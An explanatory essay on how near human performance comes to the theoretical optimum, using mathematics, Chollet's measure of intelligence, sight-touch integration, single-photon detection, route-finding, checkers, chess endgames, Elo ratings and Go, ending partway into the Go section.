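# Are human brains near the limit in mathematics, and how much further could machines go?

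## What it means to be near the limit of a skill

Researchers disagree about how close human intelligence is to the best any system could achieve. Some think able people already get nearly as much out of what they know as any system could, so machines will mainly add speed and memory. Others think the brain is badly suited to advanced mathematics, because it did not evolve for mathematics, and leaves a great deal undone. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides mean different limits when they say "near the limit".

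The *optimum* on a task is the best result any system could reach under a stated rule about what it may use. *Headroom* is the gap between the best human performance and the optimum. Where nobody knows the optimum, the best known performance takes its place.

Mathematics is the usual example because anyone with the training can check an answer, and because the work needs no experiment. A mathematician starts with everything the problem requires and only has to think, whereas a chemist has to wait for the reaction. Clifford Sosin, quoted in the economist Noah Smith's newsletter Noahpinion, puts mathematics and coding among the subjects where reasoning fills the gaps between known facts extremely well. He thinks that in most other subjects even a very clever reasoner soon runs short of facts.

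A *proof* is a chain of reasoning that starts from agreed assumptions, called axioms, and permanently establishes a statement. A *conjecture* is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. It is one kind of *open problem*, a question whose answer nobody has proved yet. According to Noahpinion, the Jacobian conjecture, a statement about polynomials, was open for 87 years before an AI model disproved it in 2026.

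Most proofs are prose for other mathematicians, who fill in the skipped steps. A *formal proof* spells out every step in a language strict enough for a computer to check. *Lean* is both a language of this kind and the program that checks the proofs. *Mathlib* is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, and new formal proofs can build on its theorems.

The machines in this debate are mostly *language models*, programs trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next *token*, which is a word or part of one. They write their answers by predicting one token at a time. The number of tokens a model writes to reach an answer roughly measures how much it has reasoned.

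### Four standards of comparison

The most generous standard gives the ideal performer unlimited time, memory and energy. Its main appeal is that the optimum depends only on the task, so it doesn't change when somebody builds a faster computer. In noughts and crosses, the optimum is perfect play. In mathematics, a performer with unlimited time could write out every possible string of symbols, shortest first, check each one, and eventually find a proof of any statement that has one.

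The problem with this standard is that "sooner or later" allows unlimited time. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10^170 strings of just 100 symbols, while the observable universe has something like 10^80 atoms. Compared with a performer who can get through that list, the best living mathematician, a weak student and any machine that anyone could build all look about equally hopeless. The standard therefore sets a limit but is almost no help in judging who is closer to it.

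A second approach holds the information fixed and compares a person with an *ideal observer*, a hypothetical performer that makes the best possible use of the information the person receives. The comparison separates the mistakes the person could have avoided from the ones nobody could. Suppose someone watches 100 tosses of a fair coin, counts the heads, and then has to guess the toss of a second coin whose chance of landing heads equals the share of heads just counted. An ideal observer guesses right about 54 per cent of the time. Someone who ignores the 100 tosses and always says "heads" is right 50 per cent of the time, so intelligence can add only about four percentage points here.

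Some researchers believe that much of life resembles that second coin. In a passage quoted by Noahpinion, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to have no meaningful advantage over trained people, especially teams, in forecasting things like elections. They think most of the remaining error is unavoidable, and people are already close to the lowest error possible.

But the same-information standard ignores the time and effort that thinking takes. An ideal observer immediately sees everything that follows from its information. This hardly matters for the coin, but in mathematics, working out what follows is nearly the whole problem. If a statement has a proof, it follows from the axioms, so an ideal observer who had the axioms would know the answer. In mathematics, the same-information standard is therefore equivalent to the unlimited one, and no error counts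 as unavoidable.

A standard that also holds time, memory and energy fixed is therefore appealing. Psychologists call a performer *resource-rational* if it makes the best use of limited amounts of all three. A person who estimates a sum instead of working it out may be doing the best thing possible with ten seconds and an ordinary *working memory*, the few items that anyone can hold and manipulate in mind at once. This is a fair way to judge someone's method, but it is easy to abuse, because anyone looks optimal if enough of their weaknesses are counted as constraints. It also can't settle whether some other kind of system could go further, since that depends on whether the system would face the same constraints.

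The last standard is how much skill a learner gains from each unit of experience. OpenAI's program Five learned the video game Dota 2 and beat human players, but after practising against it for a few days, the humans could beat it. *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022) puts the program's training at 45,000 years of play, compared with fewer than ten for a human professional, a difference that match scores don't show.

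Measuring learners by how much experience they use leaves out the level they finally reach. A learner that uses experience efficiently can still end up mediocre, and an inefficient one can become a champion with enough practice. It is also hard to say where experience starts. A newborn has had none, but its brain is the product of a very long evolutionary history, and whether to count that history as experience is a matter of choice.

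### Chollet's conversion ratio

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, gave the most precise statement of the per-experience standard in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He complained that his field kept measuring skill and calling it intelligence. An experimenter can bring a system to any level of skill at a fixed task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, but the system may still be helpless at the next task.

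Chollet uses the example of chess. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn, and it's reasonable to infer that the person is intelligent. A chess program may have acquired its skill in an entirely different way. Chollet concludes that skill at a task doesn't by itself demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is learning a broad range of new skills.

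He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over some stated range of tasks. Without the weights and averages, the core of his formula for a single task is a fraction:

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the learner has to supply because the training did not contain it. Priors are how much of the solution the learner had before training began. Experience is how much relevant new information it took in during training. Chollet expresses all three in terms of the lengths of the shortest computer programs that would do the job, an idea from algorithmic information theory. The full definition multiplies the fraction by the skill reached and the value of the task, then averages over the range of tasks.

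Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6. The first used priors and experience totalling 0.5, and the second used 1.0. The first scores 1.2 and the second 0.6. Chollet treats computing effort, time and energy separately, so a learner that needs many hours may still be efficient in his main sense.

There is no general way to find the shortest program for a task, so nobody can compute a person's score directly from the formula. It works better as a guide to designing tests. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is a set of small coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must infer from a few examples. The puzzles are meant to require only knowledge close to what people are born with.

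In March 2026 Chollet drew a much bigger conclusion, in a series of posts on X that Noahpinion reproduces and calls highly controversial. He wrote that intelligence is "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and that people are wrong to imagine it as a quantity like height that can increase forever, so that some future AI might have an IQ of 10,000. He compared increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller, because once the ball is nearly spherical, further work makes little visible difference.

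He said that smart people are not quite at the limit, and that machines will have other advantages: faster processing, unlimited working memory, and unlimited storage with perfect recall. But he thought people could mostly get those too, by using external tools.

That combines three claims that need separate treatment: the skill has a limit, people are near it, and tools can close most of the remaining gap.

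The limit seems real, because any body of experience contains a finite amount of information and no learner can extract more than is there. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply from April 2026, the programmer Alex Towell identifies the ideal as Solomonoff induction. This mathematical method of prediction, which no actual computer can run, considers every explanation a computer program could express and gives more weight to the shorter ones.

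Chollet conjectured that people are near the bound but did not measure whether they are. Towell agrees because people score about 85 per cent on ARC from very few examples while AI systems score much lower, but this is weak support. Machines have since caught up on the original puzzles, with the ARC Prize Foundation verifying a score of 97.5 per cent in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). That doesn't refute Chollet, since the machine may have needed vastly more experience to get there. More importantly, a high human score on puzzles that fit human priors is very little evidence of how people compare with an ideal learner, in mathematics or anywhere else.

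### Where the claim is weakest

Even if people are near the bound in Chollet's sense, further improvements need not be marginal. Mathematics relies on long chains of steps, and small differences in reliability multiply along a chain. Someone who gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and never checks, will complete 100 steps without a slip about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, the chance rises to about 90 per cent, though the two reasoners would look almost the same on a graph of reliability per step. This doesn't contradict Chollet's definition, because his ratio concerns learning, not slips. But it does mean we can't infer from "the ball is nearly round" that the results are nearly as good as they can get.

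How near people are to the limit also depends on the task. Extra intelligence barely helps in guessing the second coin but helps a great deal in chess. Smith, who proposed his own version of the near-limit idea a year before Chollet, suggests in Noahpinion that people may have approached the theoretical maximum in a few specialities, such as finding patterns in sparse data and turning them into judgement. He expects AI to become better at mathematics than Terence Tao, often called the greatest living mathematician, but thinks it may never be much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to have lunch. Someone who accepts the near-limit idea can therefore still think that people are nowhere near the limit in mathematics. That seems the natural position for them to take, since the best reason for expecting a low ceiling was unavoidable error, which mathematics doesn't have.

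A more radical objection is that "near the limit of intelligence" has no definite meaning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and argue that no one can combine those abilities into a single score without being arbitrary. One set of weights might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, while another, about as plausible, would give a very different number. They also point out that the usual weights heavily favor humans, who chose them. Humans are good with language, but they are bad at holding things in working memory, slow at arithmetic, and unable to work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

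Chollet agrees that intelligence isn't like height. But his ratio is also a single number once somebody has chosen the range of tasks and the weights, and that choice makes it arbitrary too. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his definition, raises the same worry. One speaker can't believe that a single number could sum up general intelligence, and the other agrees but notes that defenders of IQ can point to its success in prediction. This objection is strong against sweeping verdicts on "human intelligence" but much weaker against a claim about one task under one stated standard, such as the claim that the best mathematicians find proofs about as well as their working memory allows.

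The No Free Lunch theorem leaves open whether the human way of learning suits mathematics well or badly. The theorem is that no method of learning beats any other when results are averaged over all possible problems, and Towell infers from it that the human ball is round only in the directions that evolution tested. But the average includes endless problems with no pattern, which no one will want to solve, while mathematics is full of pattern. Only evidence about actual brains and actual mathematics can show how well the two fit.

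Towell's objection to the claim about tools is much better. A notebook extends what a person can store, but not how many things the person can relate to one another at once. Someone who writes 500 variables in a notebook, he says, still has to reason about them roughly seven at a time, and so will miss a pattern that exists only in all 500 together. His example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein, in which thousands of parts all affect one another at once. People had worked on that problem for decades, with supercomputers. In Noahpinion, Smith makes a similar point about teams, that colleagues can pool only what each of them can grasp and put into words.

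A person with enough paper and patience could carry out any calculation that a computer can, so those 500-variable patterns are out of reach only in practice. But the practical limit is the one that matters, because doing AlphaFold's arithmetic by hand would take many lifetimes, and whoever did it might still see no pattern in the pages. Chollet's claim depends heavily on the word "mostly." How heavily depends on whether a given piece of mathematics breaks into parts small enough for a person to hold in mind. Whether machines now reason better than people or only reason more is a separate question with its own evidence.

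### Ten digits times ten digits, in the head

The four standards can be far apart, for example when a practised mental calculator has to multiply two ten-digit numbers without paper.

The ordinary school method needs 100 products of single digits, one for each pairing, and then a lot of adding. The version better suited to mental calculation works out the answer one digit at a time from the right. For each digit, the person adds up the products that belong in that column, keeps the last digit of the total and carries the rest. The running total never passes 900, so it has at most three digits. Most of the burden comes from remembering the 20 digits of the original numbers and, by the end, up to 20 digits of the answer.

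*With unlimited resources*, the optimum is the exact product every time, however long it takes. Our calculator can get close to that. An error rate of one step in 1,000, counting each product together with its addition as one step, still gives a correct answer about nine times in ten, and a second pass will catch many of the remaining errors. Surprisingly, the standard that is hardest to approach in mathematics generally is easy to approach here, because multiplication has a short recipe that always works, whereas nobody has one for finding proofs.

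The condition *with the same information* makes no difference here, because the two numbers determine the product and every error comes from whoever or whatever does the calculation. It would matter if the numbers came over a bad telephone line. If each of the 20 digits had a 1 per cent chance of coming through wrong, with no hint of which ones, even a flawless calculator would get the right product only about 82 per cent of the time. A human who managed 80 per cent would then have almost no room to improve.

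*With the same time, memory and energy*, the answer depends on how the resources are described. At one step a second, the 100 steps take a minute and 40 seconds. An ordinary computer processor multiplies numbers of this size in about a billionth of a second, so it could do the job about a hundred billion times in the same period. By that measure, the human is extremely far from the limit. But if the resources are one small step per second and room for a handful of items in mind, an ideal performer would have to work much as the human calculator does. A method the mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba found in 1960 splits the numbers in half and needs only about 75 digit products instead of 100, but it also requires remembering more partial results, and memory is the resource people are shortest of.

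Humans look excellent when skill is measured *per unit of experience*. A child who learns the 55 different products of single digits and a rule for carrying can in principle multiply any of the 81 quintillion possible pairs of ten-digit numbers. A pocket calculator gets them all right without learning anything, because engineers built the skill in. In Chollet's terms, its skill is all priors. It would still be rash to call the child near-optimal, because no one has worked out how much experience an ideal learner would need, and the child was taught the carrying rule instead of having to discover it.

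Someone who memorises the products of all numbers up to 99, about 5,000 facts, can treat each ten-digit number as five two-digit blocks and multiply two ten-digit numbers using 25 products instead of 100. This moves them closer to the limit in speed but further from it in skill per unit of experience, because they have learned about ninety times as many facts for a fourfold reduction in products.

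## Measuring people where the best possible result is known

Multiplying ten-digit numbers is convenient for measuring headroom because a computer can supply the perfect answer. The same method works for any task whose best possible result can be calculated. Researchers calculate that result, give people the same inputs, and report how far people fall short.

The size of the gap between people's results and the best possible result depends on how researchers score them. Someone who draws a route 5 per cent longer than the shortest one does very well if scored on length, but fails if scored on whether they found the shortest route.

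### Combining sight and touch

A person who holds a small block while looking at it has two estimates of its size, one from the eyes and one from the fingers. Over many attempts, both estimates scatter around the true size. The *standard deviation* measures the typical error, and its square is the *variance*. An ideal observer combines the two estimates in the way that gives the smallest variance.

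The usual calculation assumes that neither sense is biased and that their errors are independent and follow a bell curve. *Visual-haptic integration with pliers and tongs* gives the resulting rule, which is a weighted average with each sense weighted in proportion to one divided by its variance. If the standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the variance of the combined estimate is

$$\frac{s_1^2\,s_2^2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}$$

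With errors of 3 millimetres for sight and 4 for touch, sight gets 16/25 of the weight and touch gets 9/25. The combined variance is 144/25, or 5.76, so the combined error is 2.4 millimetres. Touch improves the estimate even though it is less precise than sight.

Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested people against this rule in 2002. According to *The effect of active hand movement on visually perceived depth direction*, they asked participants to judge width by sight and touch, and made the visual information less reliable by adding noise. The noisier the picture, the less people relied on it, until touch dominated. Experimenters using this method also measure how precisely people judge size with each sense alone, then check whether using both improves precision as much as the formula predicts. In Ernst and Banks's experiment, the improvement was close to the prediction.

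Adding visual noise makes it easier to tell whether people weight sight and touch by their reliability. With errors of 3 for sight and 4 for touch, someone who simply averaged the two would have an error of 2.5, against 2.4 for the ideal observer, and an experiment could easily miss the difference. If noise raises the visual error to 8, the ideal observer gives sight only a fifth of the weight and has an error of about 3.6. The simple average has an error of about 4.5, which is worse than touch alone.

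Allen and Goldreich (2026) tested the optimal rule against such rivals in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*. Participants held a disk edge-on between thumb and index finger, so they could judge its size from the distance between the fingers and from how its curve pressed into the skin. Allen and Goldreich concluded that people combined the two cues optimally, rather than using only the more reliable one or taking a plain average.

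"Optimal" here means only that a person does as well as an ideal observer who starts from the same blurred estimates. Someone with poor eyesight and numb fingers could therefore get a perfect score, even though a cheap pair of calipers would measure more accurately than anyone.

### Detecting a single photon

To judge the senses themselves, researchers need a physical limit to compare them with. Light comes in photons, so the limit for vision is the weakest possible flash, a single photon.

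In *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016) used a crystal that occasionally turns one photon into a pair. When a camera detected one photon of the pair, the experimenters knew the other was on its way to the participant's eye. Three men in their twenties sat in a light-proof chamber for more than half an hour to let their eyes adapt. In each trial they heard two sounds about 0.8 seconds apart, said which one had come with the light, and rated their confidence from 1 to 3.

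Of 30,767 trials, 2,420 turned out to contain exactly one photon. The men chose correctly in 51.6 per cent of these, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they were most confident, they were right 60 per cent of the time.

The best possible score is also low. Tinsley and colleagues estimate that only about 6 per cent of the single-photon trials produced a signal in the retina, because the other photons were lost on the way or not absorbed. A person who used every signal perfectly and guessed on the other trials would be right about 53 per cent of the time. The men therefore achieved roughly half of the possible improvement over guessing, but the margin of error on their score is about one percentage point, so the true share could be much smaller or nearly all of it.

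The experimenters also calculated how well an ideal detector would do with the eye's known noise and losses, and the men did no better. This makes the result physically plausible, but it doesn't show that the men reached the limit. The overall result also narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and no participant's results were significant alone. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* cites another experiment with a single-photon source, from which researchers concluded that people detected hardly any of the retina's single-photon signals. If Tinsley and colleagues are right, the brain wastes little of what the retina sends it in this task, but the evidence is still thin.

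### The dispute over optimal perception

In *Suboptimality in Perceptual Decision Making* (2018), Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison attacked the practice of calling perception optimal. They listed many experiments in which people fell short, and argued that whether behaviour counts as optimal depends heavily on what the researcher assumes. To define an ideal observer, a researcher has to specify the noise, the prior expectations, the penalty for each kind of mistake and the rule for deciding. A researcher who is free to adjust all of these can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Rahnev and Denison wanted their colleagues to stop asking whether people are optimal and to model how people decide.

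*The Subjective Visual Vertical and the Subjective Haptic Vertical* warns that the standard prediction holds only if the errors of the two senses are uncorrelated. For the block, if the errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both senses depend on a shared sense of where the hand is, the smallest achievable error would be about 2.9 millimetres instead of 2.4. A researcher therefore can't tell from the answers a person gives using both senses whether an error of 2.9 is as accurate as possible or 20 per cent worse.

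Defenders of ideal observers replied that the optimum is a useful benchmark, because a gap between it and actual performance shows researchers where to look for an explanation. They also pointed out that experiments can prove a model wrong if the researcher fixes its assumptions in advance. That seems right for the best experiments on sight and touch, where the researcher measures each sense separately and has little left to adjust. In their reply to the commentators, Rahnev and Denison concluded that behaviour is sensible but not globally optimal.

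Some later work tries to explain why people fall short of the best possible result. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* distinguishes people who use the wrong rule from people who use the right rule but apply it imprecisely. It also lists many failures, including experiments in which people combining cues gave one sense too much weight. On balance, Rahnev and Denison are right that there's no good case for calling perception optimal in general, although people come close in some simple tasks.

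### Short routes through many points

The *travelling salesman problem* asks for the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. With $n$ points there are $(n-1)!/2$ possible routes, which is 181,440 for ten points and about 60 million billion for twenty. A computer that checked a thousand routes a second would need three minutes for ten points and about two million years for twenty. Better methods avoid most of that checking, and in 1986 a computer found a guaranteed shortest route through 2,392 points in 27 hours.

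People with no training are surprisingly good at finding short routes through a set of points. *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem* (MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle, 2000) summarises experiments from 1996 in which volunteers had up to five minutes to draw each route. On six ten-point problems, the average human route was 3.8 per cent longer than the shortest one, and for each problem at least one volunteer found the shortest route. On seven twenty-point problems, the average human route was 6.3 per cent too long, and the best human routes were 1.5 per cent too long. A simple computer method that always goes to the nearest unvisited point produced routes that averaged 6.0 per cent too long on the ten-point problems and 11.5 per cent too long on the twenty-point problems.

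The volunteers also differed very little in skill. Someone who did well on one problem was no more likely than anyone else to do well on the next. This would be very unusual in a mathematics class, and it suggests that people solve these problems with an ability that nearly everyone shares.

*Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (Dry, Lee and colleagues, 2006) tested larger problems. Forty people each solved one problem at every size from 10 to 120 points, in steps of ten, with no time limit. The gap between their routes and the shortest possible ones grew with the number of points at first, but levelled off at around 11 per cent beyond 70 points. Each extra point added about 1.7 seconds, so a 120-point route took about three and a half minutes.

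An 11 per cent gap is small, given that a route visiting 100 scattered points in random order is typically more than six times as long as the shortest one. But the true gap may be somewhat larger, because Dry and colleagues estimated the optimum with *simulated annealing*, a method that improves a route through random changes but isn't guaranteed to find the shortest. If their estimate for 100 points were 2 per cent too long, people's routes would be about 13 per cent longer than the shortest.

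People seem to manage this by seeing groups of points. In an experiment reported in *Use of clustering in human solutions of the traveling salesperson problem*, 67 people divided 40 arrangements of points into clusters and later drew routes through them. For 52 per cent of the arrangements, the routes visited every point in one cluster before moving to the next. In *Disentangling perceptual and analytical processes*, Baradaran, VanDrunen and colleagues (2026) also attribute good routes mainly to perception and say the role of deliberate skills such as forward planning is unclear.

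Most of these results come from a single attempt, so they probably underestimate what people can do. In *People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space*, Acuña and Parada (2010) let 28 people try each of 28 problems as often as they liked, and told them the length of every route. Their last routes were significantly shorter than their first. When they changed a route, they tended to keep the links that belonged to the shortest possible route, even though nobody told them which those were. But this ability faded with repeated attempts, and Acuña and Parada suggest that people eventually ran out of ideas.

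### Marion Tinsley and perfect checkers

Checkers, or draughts, has a different kind of optimum. If both sides play perfectly, each position is a win, a loss or a draw, and neither player can do better than that result.

In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved that the game is a draw from the normal starting position. Checkers has about 500 billion billion possible positions, too many to examine one by one. The team first worked backwards from the end of the game. They found the result of every position with one piece on the board, used those results to settle every position with two, and continued until they had settled all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Another program searched forwards from the starting position until it reached positions with known results. It could skip most positions because proving a draw requires only one adequate reply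 to each opposing move.

Marion Tinsley, the best human checkers player, lost only three games between 1950 and 1991, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. The journalist Kenneth Chang reported that by 1990 Tinsley had won every tournament he had entered since 1950. Schaeffer's program Chinook finished second to him in that year's United States championship. Tinsley narrowly beat it in a title match in 1992, but illness forced him to withdraw from the 1994 rematch, and he died eight months later. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human player.

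Tinsley's record is probably the best evidence that a person can nearly reach the optimum in a difficult intellectual game, though it isn't quite a measurement. A mistake loses a game only if the opponent exploits it, so Tinsley could have made many more errors than his three losses suggest. The possibility of a draw also helps a cautious player, who needs only to avoid losing. According to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*, Tinsley's opponents played dull games in the hope of a draw, so they can't have tested him as hard as they might have.

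The written knowledge of the game was also very good. Grandmasters had suspected for decades that perfect play leads to a draw. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared the main lines of their proof with human analysis, they found only unimportant errors in the human work.

People may fall much further short of perfect play in positions they don't usually study. In one ten-piece position, one side can force a win, but doing so takes 279 moves, counting both players' moves. A player could be nearly perfect in ordinary tournaments and still have no idea what to do in that position.

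### Chess endings, one move at a time

Computers have solved chess for positions with few pieces, though not from the starting position. A *tablebase* lists the result of perfect play in every such position. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used a tablebase covering all positions with six pieces or fewer to judge every move played from them, whereas Tinsley's record shows only the results of games.

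The researchers call a move a *blunder* if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They took 24.6 million positions from amateur games on an internet server, most of them very fast games, and 880,000 from tournament games between the world's strongest players. They left out lost positions, where no move can make the result worse.

To measure difficulty, they divided the number of blunders available by the number of legal moves. If a player has 20 legal moves and 10 of them are blunders, the *blunder potential* is 0.5, which is the chance that a random move would be a blunder. Anderson and colleagues found that a simple model fits the results fairly well. It treats each sound move as $c$ times as likely as each blunder, so for a blunder potential of $\beta$ the chance of a blunder is

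$$\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}$$

The best fit was about $c = 15$ for the amateurs and $c = 100$ for the tournament players. Putting those values into the formula gives these approximate error rates:

| Blunder potential | Random move | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 1.6% | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 38% | 8% |

The strongest players therefore play almost perfectly in ordinary positions, but they make noticeably more mistakes in positions where nearly every available move is wrong. Even a small error rate adds up over a game, as it does over the steps of a long proof.

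Skill reduced errors at every level of difficulty, but difficulty mattered more. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3. Anderson and colleagues tried to predict which moves were blunders in a sample where half were. They were right 75 per cent of the time using information about the position, 55 per cent using the players' ratings alone, and 53 per cent using the time left. For any one position, however, ratings predicted blunders with 62 per cent accuracy.

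In a few common positions, stronger players made more errors than weaker ones. In the examples Anderson and colleagues show, the player had a forced win, so giving it up couldn't have been a clever long-term plan. The researchers don't have an explanation for why stronger players did worse in these positions.

In games with three minutes per player, extra time made little difference to the blunder rate once a player had more than about ten seconds left, but the rate rose sharply when the clock had almost run out. Stronger players benefited more from extra time. Players blundered more often on moves they spent longer on, presumably because they took longer when they didn't know what to do. These results don't show that an hour's thought would be useless, since no player had that long.

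### Which tasks bring people close to the optimum

Results on the travelling salesman problem suggest that people's performance depends on more than the number of possibilities to search. Chronicle, MacGregor and Ormerod (2006), in *Optimizing and "Pessimizing"*, asked people to draw the shortest and the longest routes through a set of points. Both tasks have the same number of possible routes, but people were significantly worse at finding long ones, where they also did worse than a simple program that always goes to the farthest unvisited point. People seem to do well when a task matches something the visual system already does well. Neighbouring points look as if they belong together, which helps people find a short route but not a long one.

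People also do better when they have few options to weigh. Most experiments behind the claims of optimal perception offered only two choices. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, ran four experiments with more than two, and found that most of the information in the senses never reached the stage at which people decide. In chess endings, performance depends on the proportion of bad options, and strong players are nearly perfect when most legal moves are sound.

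People also do better when they perceive the evidence than when they have to reason about it. When guessing someone's occupation from a description, they tend to ignore how common each occupation is, but in perceptual tasks they often make good use of how common things are. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* proposes that this happens because people fail to allow for the errors their own thinking adds when they combine information. If so, we can infer little about how well someone will do in a long argument from how well they combine sight and touch.

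Practice can make up for a brain that is poorly suited to a task. Evolution didn't prepare anyone for checkers, yet Tinsley almost stopped losing. But he had fixed rules, decades of games with clear results, and opponents who kept bringing him back to similar positions. A mathematician working on an open problem also has fixed rules, but gets far fewer clear results and much less practice on similar problems.

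How much a small error matters also depends on the task. A travelling-salesman route that is 5 per cent too long is still useful, and so is an estimate that is slightly off. A proof with one false step may contain valuable ideas, but it does not establish the theorem unless somebody can repair the step. In that respect, proving a theorem is more like playing a chess endgame position with only one winning move, where even the best players blunder fairly often.

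However, these tasks are not a fair sample of human thinking. A task could be included only if somebody had calculated the optimum, which favours small problems and problems with simple rules. Even the chess endings cover only the last few moves, and nobody knows the optimum for the whole game.

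## Measuring people where only a stronger player can show the gap

Go and chess are still unsolved. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, far too many for the method that solved checkers. To estimate how far people fall short of perfect play in these games, researchers have to compare them with the only available substitute, a program that plays better than any human.

If a program reliably beats the best human, that human falls short of perfect play by at least the program's lead, because perfect play is at least as good as the program's. The full gap could be larger, but we can't tell from the program's results how much better a perfect player would be.

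A program has to be stronger than the people it judges. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) points out that a program of merely human strength couldn't recognise an improvement in human play. Chess had no program stronger than its best players until the late 1990s, and Go had none until 2016, so the best players couldn't be measured this way before then.

### How Elo ratings work

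Players usually express a lead in Elo points, a system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A player whose rating is $d$ points higher than the opponent's has an expected score per game of

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. With a 200-point lead, the stronger player's expected score is about 0.76. With an 800-point lead, the power of ten is $10^{-2}$, or 0.01, so the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over 100 games, the weaker player would score about one point, from one win or two draws.

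Big gaps are hard to measure directly. If the weaker player happens to score two points in those 100 games instead of one, the estimated gap falls from about 800 rating points to about 680. Testers therefore prefer to measure a large gap in stages, using a chain of players who are each a little stronger than the last.

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating wouldn't change its predictions. A rating therefore only measures a player against others in the same pool, who have played one another or have opponents in common.

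### Chess players and chess engines

In December 2026 Magnus Carlsen was the highest-rated human chess player, at 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). It was his lowest rating since 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind. The strongest chess programs, or *engines*, are rated far higher. The free engine Stockfish 19 has a rating of 3905 on the list kept by the engine tester Stefan Pohl (2026).

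Little connects the two rating lists, because the best engines and the best people almost never play serious games against each other now. Pohl chose 3905 as the fixed point of his list, and he could have chosen 1,000 without affecting anything else on it. He calls his points "Celo", for computer Elo, because he thinks engine chess no longer has any realistic human numbers. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from 3905 gives 1,101 points, and the formula then predicts that he would draw one game in about 280 and lose the rest, but that prediction depends on Pohl's choice of 3905.

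Even an engine's rating varies between lists. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. The lists cover two variants of chess in which the pieces start in shuffled positions. This 264-point difference is a good reason not to take any exact figure for the human deficit seriously.

Players can also be compared by thinking time, without a rating list. When Stockfish's developers released version 11 in 2020, they estimated that on an ordinary four-core computer it could match the human champion using a thousandth of the champion's time, or 0.18 seconds for a move on which the champion spent three minutes. This was an estimate, not a match result, but it leaves little doubt that the program's lead is enormous. It doesn't show that the program thinks a thousand times better, because the program can examine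 many positions in that time. Pohl reports that Stockfish 19 examines about 500,000 positions a second on a single processor thread, or about 90,000 in 0.18 seconds.

### Why draws squeeze the ratings together

Checkers is a draw with perfect play, and most experts expect that chess is too, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, two nearly perfect chess players will draw almost every game, so their ratings will be almost equal even if one understands the game much better.

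Suppose an engine wins 10 games out of 100 against a rival and draws the other 90. It scores 0.55, which corresponds to a rating lead of only 35 points. An engine that won 55 games and lost 45 would have the same lead, though the first engine never lost.

This compression is visible in the engine lists. On the blitz list of the testing group CCRL (2026), the top engines draw roughly 75 to 90 per cent of their games, while most engines rated near 2700 draw fewer than 30 per cent. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates versions of Stockfish at three speeds. At the fastest, the version from January 2026 is 395 points above the one from January 2020. At the slowest, the gap is only 225 points, presumably because the older version makes fewer game-losing mistakes when it has more time.

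Testers have tried to undo the compression. A contributor to the forum thread *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?* recommends rating engines on wins and losses alone, though this gives no finite rating for an engine that never loses. Pohl starts his games from openings chosen to make draws less likely. Even so, 63.4 per cent of the 27,000 games on his current list were draws, and Black won only 40 games.

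All this makes it hard to say how much better than today's engines a player could be. Engines are still improving, and Stockfish's developers put version 19 up to 44 points above version 18, so version 18 can't have been the best possible player. But if perfect play leads to a draw, a perfect player might be rated only slightly higher than today's best engine, because it couldn't force a win against an opponent that made no losing mistakes. Measured by results, engines may already have covered most of the distance between people and perfect play, though nobody can confirm this without solving chess.

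### How far Go professionals thought they had to go

Go players have a more intuitive unit than Elo points. The weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game starts, and the number needed to make the game even measures the difference in strength.

Before 2016, top professionals commonly guessed that they would need about three such stones against a perfect player. Some were more modest. The Japanese champion Fujisawa Hideyuki reportedly said that if there were a hundred things to know about Go, he knew six or seven. These stories are hard to trace, and nobody could test the estimates at the time.

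In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. Lee said afterwards that the match had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

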